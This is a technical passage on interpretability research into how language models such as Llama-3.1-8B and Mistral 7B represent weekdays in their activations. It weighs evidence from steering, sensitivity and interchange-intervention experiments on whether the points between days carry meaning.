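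Points always exist between two centroids, even if a model never uses them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with one of Bach's *Goldberg Variations* and the Byzantine emperor Alexios I Komnenos. If z_A and z_B are their activations, then (1 − α) z_A + α z_B gives a point between them for every α from 0 to 1. The point at α = 0.5 is halfway, but no ordinary concept lies halfway between a piece of music and an emperor. Only an experiment can show whether such a point has any significance for the model.

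### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues tried this test on Mistral 7B. Plain mentions of the days produced seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon. To look for activations between the clusters, they put "very early on" or "very late on" before each day's name and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane where activations for the plain day names vary most. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that the model can map intermediate quantities to their expected place on the circle, and that its circular representations reflect time as continuous.

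The order of the words matters here, because the activation at "Monday" can reflect "very late" only if those words come first.

"Very late" pushes all seven days forwards around the ring, which requires something like a rotation. Adding the same vector to every activation would push the days on one side of the ring forwards and those on the other side backwards. But the plot doesn't include phrases unrelated to time, which might also rotate the days. A shift towards Tuesday may also cover only a small part of the distance.

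### Clock times

Gupta and colleagues measured the size of these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and added the missing comparison. They used prompts of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's name.

The largest principal component accounted for 19.5% of the variation in these activations, and 99% of the variation along it was between hours. The weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third components, where 96% of the variation was between days. The clean separation of hours and days is a finding, but the right angle between the hour component and the weekday plane is not, because principal components are always at right angles. If later hours had moved the activations far around the ring, much of the variation between hours would have appeared in the weekday plane, but 99.8% of the variation among the hour averages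 lay outside it.

The remaining 0.2% did move the days in the direction that Engels and colleagues had seen. The largest shift was 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. If the ring worked as a clock, 24 hours would cover 51.4° and each hour about 2.1°. If the centroid for Monday stood for noon, midnight would be 25.7° away. The largest shift is about a quarter of that distance, or three hours.

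Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size, so the size of the time-of-day shifts isn't evidence that they represent time. Every phrase in this comparison was two tokens long, so length can't explain the result. Early hours did consistently shift back and late hours forward, and a weak representation of time is one possible explanation.

A defender of continuity could also reply that a continuous feature need not change at a constant speed. The activation might stay near Monday's for most of the day and move to Tuesday's in the last few minutes before midnight. Prompts with times an hour apart could miss this.

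Gupta and colleagues ran a steering experiment relevant to this possibility. They used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and changed the activation at the day's name. To find the predicted hour, they added up the model's probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time, such as "7pm" and "19:00", and took an average that wraps around midnight. They excluded sentence openings for which the model strongly favoured one hour, because steering could hardly change those predictions, and were left with twelve openings, or 84 prompts.

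They compared movement along the ring with two other changes of the same length. One followed the difference between the activations for late and early times, with its component along the ring removed. The other followed a random direction at right angles to the ring.

| Change to the day's activation | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | less than 0.02 hours |
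| Random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

A change of 0.02 hours is 72 seconds. Under the clock reading, moving from noon to the halfway point should have changed the predicted time by 12 hours. The effect of the off-ring direction shows that later layers use the day's activation to predict the hour, so the lack of an effect along the ring can't be due to the model ignoring that activation. The result also counts against a fast crossing near midnight, because the halfway point would then stand for a time close to midnight, and moving there should still have changed the prediction.

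### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent doubt about which day the writer meant, with probability divided between the two. The outputs of Llama-3.1-8B give some reason to expect this. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, asked the model questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, and plotted its probabilities for the next token. The plot has seven clusters in a rough circle, because when the model answers Monday it also gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday. Moving along the curve through these clusters shifts probability from one day to its neighbour.

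Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Their main set had five levels of confidence, from "always" on one day and "never" on the other, through "sometimes" on both, to "never" on the first day and "always" on the second. Combining these levels with all 21 pairs of days, both orders of each pair and 32 sentence endings gave 6,720 prompts. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop, which comes after both days.

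They described each activation by its angle around the ring and its distance from the centre, with the ring itself at 1. If the ring represents uncertainty, a sentence more evenly balanced between two days should change the activation's angle, moving it along the arc towards the other day. If the days are discrete states that a sentence can express more or less strongly, the activation should keep its angle and move inwards along a spoke, which is a line from the centre through one day's centroid.

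For days two apart, the activations' average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 for fully committed sentences to 0.43 for evenly balanced ones. Across all separations, the fall was between 21% and 27%. When the sentence favoured the other day of the pair, between 76% and 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke, and they moved outwards as the stated confidence rose. Five more sets of prompts, which expressed the uncertainty through odds, percentages and other wording, gave the same pattern. The model seems to represent degrees of confidence by distance along the spokes.

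The angles are harder to interpret than the distances. The average offset from the nearest spoke was 0.19 days for committed sentences and 0.22 days for balanced ones. Activations spread evenly between Monday and Wednesday would average 0.5 days from the nearer of those two spokes, but only 0.25 days from the nearest of all seven, so the small offsets are weak evidence against an even spread. The plots are better evidence. For candidate days two or three apart, they show two clusters, one near each day, with no continuous trail along the arc.

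For neighbouring days, the two spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, and the gap between neighbours is the one in dispute. The full stop is also a less favourable place to look than the day's name, because in ordinary text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens. This test may therefore not show how the model represents an uncertain day at the name itself.

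### How averaging creates a midpoint

Averaging can also create an intermediate value in the balanced sentences. Suppose that for "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday", half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all 0.43 from the centre. Their average lies 0.27 from the centre in Tuesday's direction, even though no sentence mentioned Tuesday.

The illusion is more convincing for neighbouring days. Suppose every activation is exactly at Monday or exactly at Tuesday, and the share at Tuesday rises as the wording changes.

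| Share of activations at Tuesday | Angle of the average, as a fraction of the step | Distance of the average from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 |

The averages follow the ring closely in almost equal steps, although no activation lies in the gap. Gupta and colleagues avoided this error by separating the two clusters before averaging.

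A small shift in an average is ambiguous in the same way. If the average for "very late on Monday" lies 6.3° ahead of the centroid for Monday, every activation may have moved by 6.3°, or about 13% of them may have jumped to Tuesday. A plot of the individual activations would show which had happened.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Prompts written for an experiment cover only the intermediate values the researcher thinks of, so Gupta and colleagues also searched FineWeb, a large collection of web text, for excerpts of exactly 16 tokens that end in a weekday. They found 49,678 such excerpts, used about a third of them to locate the weekday plane, and projected the layer-28 activations for the other 32,799 onto it.

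Activations for the same day scattered around their centroid with a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 ring radii apart, so the gaps between days initially appeared full. To find out why, the team replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave a set of matched contexts: seven texts with identical preceding words. They then centred the seven activations by subtracting their average from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven clusters, each in line with one day.

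The additive formula from earlier explains this, because in it the preceding words shift all seven days by the same vector. Suppose the centroids for Monday and Tuesday are at (1, 0) and (0.62, 0.78), and one context shifts every day by (−0.19, 0.39). Monday then lands at (0.81, 0.39), halfway between the two centroids. But Tuesday lands at (0.43, 1.17) in the same context, so the two days are as far apart as before. The seven positions on the ring average to zero, so the average of the seven days in this context equals the shift, and subtracting it returns Monday to (1, 0).

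This shift is 0.43 ring radii long. If the context shifts are independent of the remaining scatter, their typical length in the FineWeb sample is about √(0.65² − 0.23²) = 0.61, which is more than enough to move a day's activation into a gap between days.

The result is a measured example of a false chain. The table gives rough figures for two neighbouring days, assuming the scatter is normally distributed and equal in all directions.

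| | Contexts pooled | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square distance from the centroid | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation in any one direction | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| One day's activations that lie past the halfway line to the other | 16% | 0.3% |
| Density halfway between the days, relative to a centroid | 1.08 | 0.04 |

In the pooled data, activations would be slightly denser at the midpoint than at either centroid. Single linkage would join the two days, and a density threshold would not separate them, because there is no sparse stretch between them. Collecting more text of the same kind would only add more activations between the centroids.

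On a ring, centring does not erase the evidence for continuity. Suppose a context turned the whole ring by half a step, so that every day moved halfway to the next. The seven activations would still average to the centre, so subtracting that average would change nothing and every day would remain in a gap. If ordinary text often turned the ring this way, the gaps would have stayed full after centring.

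Smaller rotations could still be present. A standard deviation of 0.16 ring radii corresponds to about 9°, so the centred clusters are wide enough to hide a shift of 6.3°. The test shows that ordinary mentions don't fill the gaps, but it can't show that each day has exactly one position.

The search also misses some of the most promising inputs, because English usually puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night", and an activation at "Monday" can't reflect a later word. Every excerpt ends in one of the seven day names, so the search would also miss any other word whose activation falls between those of the days.

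### The limits of the weekday result

Together, the three tests favour ordered discrete values for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering experiment is the strongest evidence against time of day as the intermediate value, because it includes a direction that does change the predicted hour. The evidence against uncertainty is good for distant days and weaker for neighbours. Separate measurements of how strongly later layers respond to small changes in the activation also showed seven distinct regions.

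Gupta and colleagues' claim concerns only the spaces between the days, and they don't regard the circle itself as spurious. They note that they studied only one concept, whose discrete values may make its representation especially likely to look discrete. They leave colour and other continuously varying concepts to future work. A negative result for weekdays is therefore weak evidence about temperature, for which people write intermediate values.

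Engels and colleagues saw their shifts at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, but the results on clock times, uncertainty and ordinary text come from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Running the same tests on Mistral 7B would make the comparison more direct.

*Spokes, not a Ring* is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments or reply to them. Engels and Michaud, who co-wrote the paper whose interpretation it disputes, commented on a draft, but that doesn't mean they accept its conclusion.

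### Running the test on another chain

The same precautions apply to other features. In the earlier example of a temperature curve drawn through 10, 20 and 30 degrees, a researcher can find where 17.3 degrees lies as follows.

1. Write many sentences in which any of the four temperatures would make sense, such as "The water in the tank was 17.3 degrees", and run every sentence with every temperature.
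2. Record the activation at a token that comes after the whole number, so that it can reflect the ".3".
3. For each sentence, average the activations for 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and subtract this average from all four activations.
4. Plot the single activations before averaging those for 17.3 degrees. A single cluster at the predicted position supports continuity, but two clusters, at 10 and 20 degrees, do not.
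5. If the intermediate value comes from an added phrase, such as "slightly above 10 degrees", repeat the test with phrases of the same length that have nothing to do with temperature.

Researchers also need fewer examples when the sentences are matched. With scatter like that in the FineWeb sample, single activations vary by about 26° around the ring before centring and 9° after. Measuring an average to within about 3°, half the largest time-of-day shift, therefore takes roughly 70 unmatched sentences or nine matched ones.

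A few activations in a gap do not show that it is full. With the centred scatter from the table, about 6% of weekday activations would fall in the middle third of a gap even if the model had only seven states, compared with 33% on an evenly filled ring. In a sample of 32,799, 6% would be about 2,000 activations, which could look like a continuous trail on a crowded plot. The researcher should compare the observed count with both predictions.

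Step 3 needs particular care on an open scale, because centring removes any shift common to all the values. Moving every value up a straight stretch of a temperature curve is such a shift, whereas moving every value forwards on a ring is a rotation, which centring preserves. Suppose the phrase "slightly above" moves 10, 20 and 30 degrees each one degree up the curve. If the researcher centres the sentences with the phrase on their own average, the effect disappears. The average has to come from the same sentences without the phrase. Subtracting that average leaves in any effect that adding any phrase would have, so the researcher needs the unrelated phrases in step 5 to measure that effect.

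Some features don't allow matched contexts. In a sentence about the American Declaration of Independence, replacing 1776 with 1935 produces a false statement, and the model's activations may reflect the falsehood as well as the year. A researcher can use neutral sentences instead, such as "The house dates from 1776", but the result then applies only to years in sentences of that kind.

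## Steering along the curve

Ordinary text produces almost no activations in the gaps between the weekday clusters, but a researcher can move an activation into a gap, along a path from one day to the next, and see what the model does. Researchers have followed very similar paths in Llama-3.1-8B and found smooth changes in one experiment and abrupt steps in another.

### A curve through seven points

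The usual path is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of pieces joined end to end. Between neighbouring centroids, each coordinate of the curve is a cubic polynomial in u, the position along the curve. A periodic spline closes into a loop.

For seven days, the curve has seven pieces with four coefficients each, so every coordinate has 28 unknowns. Each piece must start at one centroid and end at the next, which gives 14 conditions. At each of the seven joins, the first and second derivatives of the two pieces must match, which gives another 14. The seven centroids therefore determine the whole curve.

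Gupta and colleagues write σ(u) for the point at position u and c for the centroid of the day named in the prompt. They replace the prompt's activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − c

Steering moves the activation along the curve and keeps whatever else it contains. Suppose Monday's centroid is at (1, 0), Tuesday's is at (0.62, 0.78), and the activation for one sentence about Monday is at (1.10, 0.05). Steering it to Tuesday moves it to (0.72, 0.83). Steering it halfway, where σ(u) is about (0.90, 0.43), moves it to (1.00, 0.48).

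The older method follows a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, write the two paths as

straight: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curved: s( (1 − t) u₀ + t u₁ )

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the activations at the two ends, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve. The straight path averages the two activations, while the curved path averages their positions and uses s to convert the result back into an activation.

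The straight path and the spline hardly differ between neighbouring days. On an evenly spaced ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path is 0.90 from the centre and the midpoint of the spline is 0.998. The paths differ much more between Monday and Thursday, where the straight path passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from every day's centroid, while the spline runs through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday.

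### Smooth outputs at layer 28

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and steered its activations in layer 28 of 32 at the last token before the answer. They averaged activations over all questions with the same answer, so their centroid for Friday represents the answer Friday, whichever day the question names.

They then drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For each question they reduced the output to eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the difference between two outputs p and q by the Hellinger distance:

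d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. Suppose the model gives the right day a probability of 90% and each of its neighbours 5%. The output for Monday is then 0.76 from the output for Tuesday, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. These distances put the outputs in calendar order.

The table gives two results for each of four tasks. The correlations compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The scores for straying come from the steering experiment, and a lower score means the outputs stayed closer to the output curve.

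| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Straying, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straying, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The correlations compare two fitted curves and involve no steering. Any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order tend to have similar path lengths. If the steps along two curves through 24 letters varied independently, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average step, the path lengths would still correlate at about 0.99. The high correlations therefore confirm a shared order and roughly similar spacing. They can't show that the model uses the stretches between the centroids, because a spline filled in those stretches on both curves.

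In their steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that the straight path also gave probability to tokens that aren't days.

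Each path's score is the sum of the distances from its outputs to the nearest points on the output curve, measured as −ln Σ √(p_i q_i). On average, straight paths were 2.8 times as far from the output curve as paths that followed the curve.

Part of this advantage may come from how the team implemented the two methods. The curved method changed only 64 components of the activation. The straight method replaced the entire activation with a blend of two averages, which also erased information about the prompt. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

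The order of the days on the curved path is also not evidence of continuity. The path from Monday to Thursday runs through the centroid for Tuesday, which is the average activation for questions whose answer is Tuesday. If putting a centroid into the model produces the matching answer, the days have to appear in order. Evidence of continuity can only come from the stretches between centroids.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, and the paths it found bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the path fit the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. This supports a close correspondence between activations and outputs at layer 28, but a spline again supplied the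 parts of the target path between the days.

### Smooth mixing without intermediate days

Close to the output, a smooth change may need nothing between the days. Consider a model that multiplies the activation by each day's centroid to get a score for that day, then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total. Suppose the similarities between days are those of the earlier circulant example with all components kept, and the scores are five times the dot products (an invented factor). Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the model gives these probabilities:

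| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% | less than 1% |
| Straight | 30% | 13% | 13% | 30% | 14% |

This model contains seven directions and nothing that represents a time between two days, yet it produces both results. Probability passes smoothly from each day to its neighbour along the spline, whereas along the straight path it moves from Monday to Thursday without Tuesday or Wednesday ever being the most probable day.

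Four layers of Llama remain after layer 28, so the real calculation is more complicated. But Gupta and colleagues argue that at such late layers, changes in the activation translate fairly directly into changes in the next-token scores. Wurgaft and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-70B fit this reading. When they grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to be added, the activations formed a stack of rings, and steering around the rings for larger numbers gave less certain answers. Late activations seem to reflect both which day the model favours and how it divides its probability. Smooth steering there is good evidence that the model can mix its answers smoothly, but weak evidence that a point between two days has its own meaning.

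### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues intervened near the start of the model instead of near the end. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they changed the activation at the day's name at layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop. They avoided arithmetic questions because the model almost has to answer those with a day. The seven day names together receive 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions but only 2% after these sentences.

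As the team moved around the ring in equal steps, the output and the late activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew steadily stronger across the layers the team recorded, from 3 to 31.

They also measured the sensitivity at each point directly, using the Jacobian. This is a matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the late activation changes as the j-th number in the early one changes. A very small change v in the early activation changes the late activation by approximately Jv.

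If v is a unit vector along the ring, |Jv| is the gain in that direction. The Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, measures sensitivity in all directions together. If v is instead a unit vector in a random direction in n dimensions, the average of |Jv|² is the squared norm divided by n.

The team measured the norm at 56 positions around the ring and at distances from its centre of up to 1.6 times its radius. The norm was lowest at the seven days. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, forming seven spokes. The table shows how many times larger the gain was between the days than at them.

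| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction off the ring | All directions (norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

A ratio of 3.71 means that the response to steering is a rounded step. If the gain rises and falls as a simple wave between one day and the next, the middle half of the gap accounts for 68% of the change in Llama, 74% in Mistral and 55% in GPT-2 XL. A perfectly even response would give 50%, and an abrupt switch almost 100%. GPT-2 XL is therefore close to even, and its norm shows almost no pattern.

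The large ratios are for the gain along the ring, which shows where the model switches from treating the activation as Monday to treating it as Tuesday. The norm is a better test of whether activations in the gaps are unlike those the model normally produces, and it differs by only 12% in Llama.

### Activation plateaus

The link between low sensitivity and familiar activations comes from earlier work on activation plateaus, regions in which changing an activation has little effect on the output. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2 activations from real text in random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random vectors did not show this plateau. They warned that the explanation might be trivial, since a model may behave oddly when given vectors unlike any it normally processes.

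In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) shifted the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. For more similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly even rate. The output also changed nearly evenly in models with random weights, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size.

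Treating a jump as a sign of two concepts and an even change as a sign of one could be misleading, because a jump between Monday and Tuesday might mean only that the model can tell them apart. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

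In Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation plateaus* (2025), the jumps came from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held these blocks' outputs fixed, but holding the attention blocks fixed made little difference. The Jacobian norm of the MLP blocks peaked where the output jumped. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateaus.

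More recent results make low sensitivity weaker evidence that an activation is natural. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared activations from real text with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. Sensitivity at a single activation did not distinguish the two kinds, but there was a barrier of high sensitivity between two real activations that was generally missing between two synthetic ones. The height of this barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with an area under the ROC curve of between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

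The barriers between weekdays fit that pattern, which supports treating the seven centroids as real states of the model. But Finlayson and colleagues also found barriers between activations from randomly chosen texts. If almost any two real activations have a barrier between them, a barrier between Monday and Tuesday is weak evidence that weekdays are more discrete than temperatures.

Sensitivity also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) steered six models at layer 2 along directions such as gender and wealth, found by contrasting pairs of prompts. Activations generally left the plateau sooner when rotated towards one of these directions than towards a mixture of two. This complicates the weekday ratios along the ring, because the ring's direction changes between days. If the days are evenly spaced, the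 ring runs parallel to the line from Sunday to Tuesday at Monday, and parallel to the line from Monday to Tuesday halfway between those two days. Some of the factor of 3.71 could therefore come from the change in direction. The norm avoids this problem, but its ratio is much smaller.

### Output words and the fitted curve

The steps could also come from the outputs. A model has seven separate words for the days, so its probabilities might switch from one word to another even if the activation varied continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this by giving zero probability to 14 tokens, each day's name with and without a space before it, and recomputing the other probabilities. The changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

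The score of each day's name changed most near that day, so no single name followed the sevenfold pattern. Random sets of 14 tokens did follow it, and the individual tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The directions the model uses to score those tokens were no more similar to the weekday directions than random tokens' directions were. Day names in the output therefore amplify the pattern but don't account for all of it.

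These controls do not change the input words. Each weekday is a single token in all three models, and a layer 2 activation has passed through so little of the network that it probably still mainly identifies the word. Steering between Monday and Tuesday at that layer may be like giving the model a blend of the two words, which later layers resolve into one or the other. The same could happen between 17 and 18 in a sentence about temperature if each number has its own token.

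The spline could also cause the high sensitivity. If the model's true path from Monday to Tuesday bends through some other part of the space, the fitted curve misses it, and the high sensitivity is a property only of the fitted curve. Gupta and colleagues accept this possibility, and point out that it would also be a problem for anyone who interprets the curve. The spokes show that moving the path inwards or outwards doesn't remove the pattern, but the true path could bend in thousands of other directions.

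The version of this objection based on activation length looks weak. A blend of two activations can be shorter than either, and Shinkle and Heimersheim note that the model's normalisation step, which rescales each vector to a standard size, responds more strongly to a change of fixed size when the vector is short. In the circulant example, the part of the activation that depends on the day is about 6% shorter halfway between days. If the activation also has a shared part three times as long as the day-dependent part, the whole activation is only about 0.5% shorter. Sensitivity through normalisation is roughly inversely proportional to length, so it would rise by about 0.5%, far less than the 12% in Llama.

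A better test would be to search for the least sensitive path between the two centroids. If every path had a barrier, the shape of the spline could not explain the barrier along it. If some path had none, the researcher could check whether phrases such as "very late on Monday" produce activations along that path.

### Layer, token and prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues steered near the output, at the answer position, while Gupta and colleagues steered near the input, at the day's name. To test how much it mattered where they steered, Gupta and colleagues tried both positions on Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday questions.

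| | The day's name in the question | The last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the day from the activation | always correct from layer 2 | 12% correct at layer 2, and not above 80% until layer 18 |
| Steering produces the right answer | about 70% of the time up to layer 14, never by layer 22 | never until layer 18, 83% by layer 31 |
| Output while moving around the ring | steps (layer 2) | smooth (layer 28) |

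The prompt made little difference to the steps. At the day's name, the gain along the ring was 3.56 times as high between days as at the days themselves, and the norm was 1.22 times as high. Both ratios were close to those for sentences about missed trains, so the different results came mainly from the position and layer.

This comparison changes the token and the layer together, but Shinkle and Heimersheim had already varied the layer alone. In GPT-2 Large, they found sharper jumps when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Steering early should therefore give sharper steps than steering late, even if the feature is the same. A researcher can make the result look more continuous by intervening closer to the output, so a claim that steering is smooth means little unless it specifies the layer.

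The two experiments also concern different variables, since the ring holds the day in the question at the day's name and the model's answer at the last token. The activations at the day's name in the middle layers may be more informative than either extreme. By those layers, the activation could have picked up information from earlier words such as "very late on", and steering it still usually changes the answer correctly up to layer 14.

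### A positive control

Neither result is conclusive without a comparison with something known to be continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues provide one outside language. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position varies continuously, so they divided its range into 100 bins and fitted a curve through the average activations for each bin. Steering along this curve produced frames in which the car moved steadily up the hill, while steering along a straight path produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

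The frames are good evidence, because a car halfway along the path looks like a car at an intermediate position. The correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and output curves is weaker evidence. The researchers calculated the output probabilities from how close each activation was to points on the activation curve, so the method guaranteed some agreement. The Mountain Car experiment also can't show how a continuous quantity behaves at layer 2 of Llama, where the weekday steps appeared.

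Temperature in a language model would be closer to the weekday case. A researcher could fit a spline through the centroids for 10, 20 and 30 degrees and measure the gain along it, using the same layer, a token in a similar position and the same number of layers before the measurement. They would then repeat this with a spline through the centroids for 12, 22 and 32 degrees.

| Where the sensitivity is lowest | Likely explanation |
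|---|---|
| At 10, 20 and 30 on one curve, and at 12, 22 and 32 on the other | the fitting method |
| At every whole number on both curves | separate states for the number tokens |
| Nowhere in particular | a continuous response |

Steps in the response for weekdays would be much stronger evidence for discrete states if temperature gave an even response under the same conditions. If temperature also gave steps, one at every whole number, the weekday steps would be little evidence for or against continuity.

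The control should also compare the outputs with those for real intermediate values, because a mixture of the two endpoint outputs can change just as smoothly. Suppose that after "10 degrees" the model gives "cold" 80%, "mild" 15% and "warm" 5%, and after "30 degrees" it gives "cold" 5%, "mild" 15% and "warm" 80%. After "20 degrees" it gives "mild" 80% and the other two 10% each. If steering halfway from 10 to 30 only mixes the two outputs, "mild" stays at 15%, and the result is a Hellinger distance of 0.49 from the real output for 20. If the halfway point works as 20 degrees, the distance should be close to zero.

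A researcher could run another control with Gupta and colleagues' prompts. Steering along the off-ring direction from early to late moved the predicted hour, so the researcher could measure the gain along that direction at the same weekday token and compare it with the gain along the ring.

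## Testing whether arithmetic uses the position on the curve

Steering along a curve shows how a model's output responds to each position, but the model may not normally use the curve to reach its answers, even if the curve is clear in its activations. To find out whether the model uses the weekday ring to work out "two days after Monday", a researcher has to test that calculation directly.

GPT-2 arranges days and months in rings, but when Engels and colleagues tested it, it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about adding days and 10 of 144 about adding months. Guessing would give 7 and 12. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who found that GPT-2 arranges the numbers up to 100 in a U shape that has no causal effect on its answers. Correlations in text can produce a ring without any arithmetic, as the circles made from present and absent words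 showed.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses part of an activation by copying that part from one prompt into another. Suppose the original prompt asks which month is one month after July, and the copied part comes from a prompt that asks which month is three months after January. Each hypothesis about the copied part predicts a different answer to the original prompt.

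| What the copied part contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | August |
| The starting month | February (one month after January) |
| The number of months to add | October (three months after July) |
| The answer | April |

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

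Copying the whole activation shows only that the information is somewhere in it. A more informative test copies a small subspace. Let h_o and h_c be the activations from the original prompt and the other prompt, and let the columns of R be unit vectors at right angles that span the subspace. The new activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

For example, suppose h_o = (1, 0, 5), h_c = (−0.9, 0.4, 2) and the subspace consists of the first two coordinates. Then h = (−0.9, 0.4, 5).

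If the answer changes as predicted, later layers use the information in the subspace, but they could use it in different ways. A model might rotate Monday's position by two steps to reach Wednesday, or use the position only to identify Monday and then do the sum elsewhere.

### Replacing a day on its circle

Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. To change the day or month in a question, they took these steps:

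1. Reduce the activations at the day's name to their first five principal components, and fit a linear map that sends the seven days to evenly spaced points on a circle.
2. Calculate where the new day should be on that circle, and write this position into the activation.
3. Replace everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the prompts.

The new position depends only on the label, so the circle's two coordinates must contain all the information about the new day. Substituting each of the other six days in each question gave 294 interventions, and doing the same with months gave 1,584.

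In early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new day. It usually had more effect than copying the first five principal components, even though the circle lies within them. However, copying the five components left the rest of the original activation in place, and that remainder could still identify the old day. The circle method replaced the rest with an average. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two dimensions hold more useful information than five. The effects weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

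The weekday plane they found by grouping SAE features also worked. They measured success by subtracting the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative number is a success. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 for the fitted circle and −2.01 for the SAE plane. These averages correspond to the new answer being about 13 times as probable as the original with the fitted circle, and about 7 times with the SAE plane. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still worked (−2.32) but the fitted circle did not (0.029). The SAE plane came from general text, which may explain why it transferred better.

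They also moved the activation at layer 5 of Mistral to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle, and recorded which day the model ranked highest at each position. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. These results can't show whether the model treats an angle between two days as a point between those days, because the highest-ranked answer is always one of the seven day names.

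These experiments are good evidence that the models use the ring to identify the day named in the question. They don't show that the models rotate around the ring, because a lookup table with seven entries would also respond correctly to each of the seven positions.

### August plus six is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the calculation itself. They asked the model which month is six months after August, asked similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and compared these with ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

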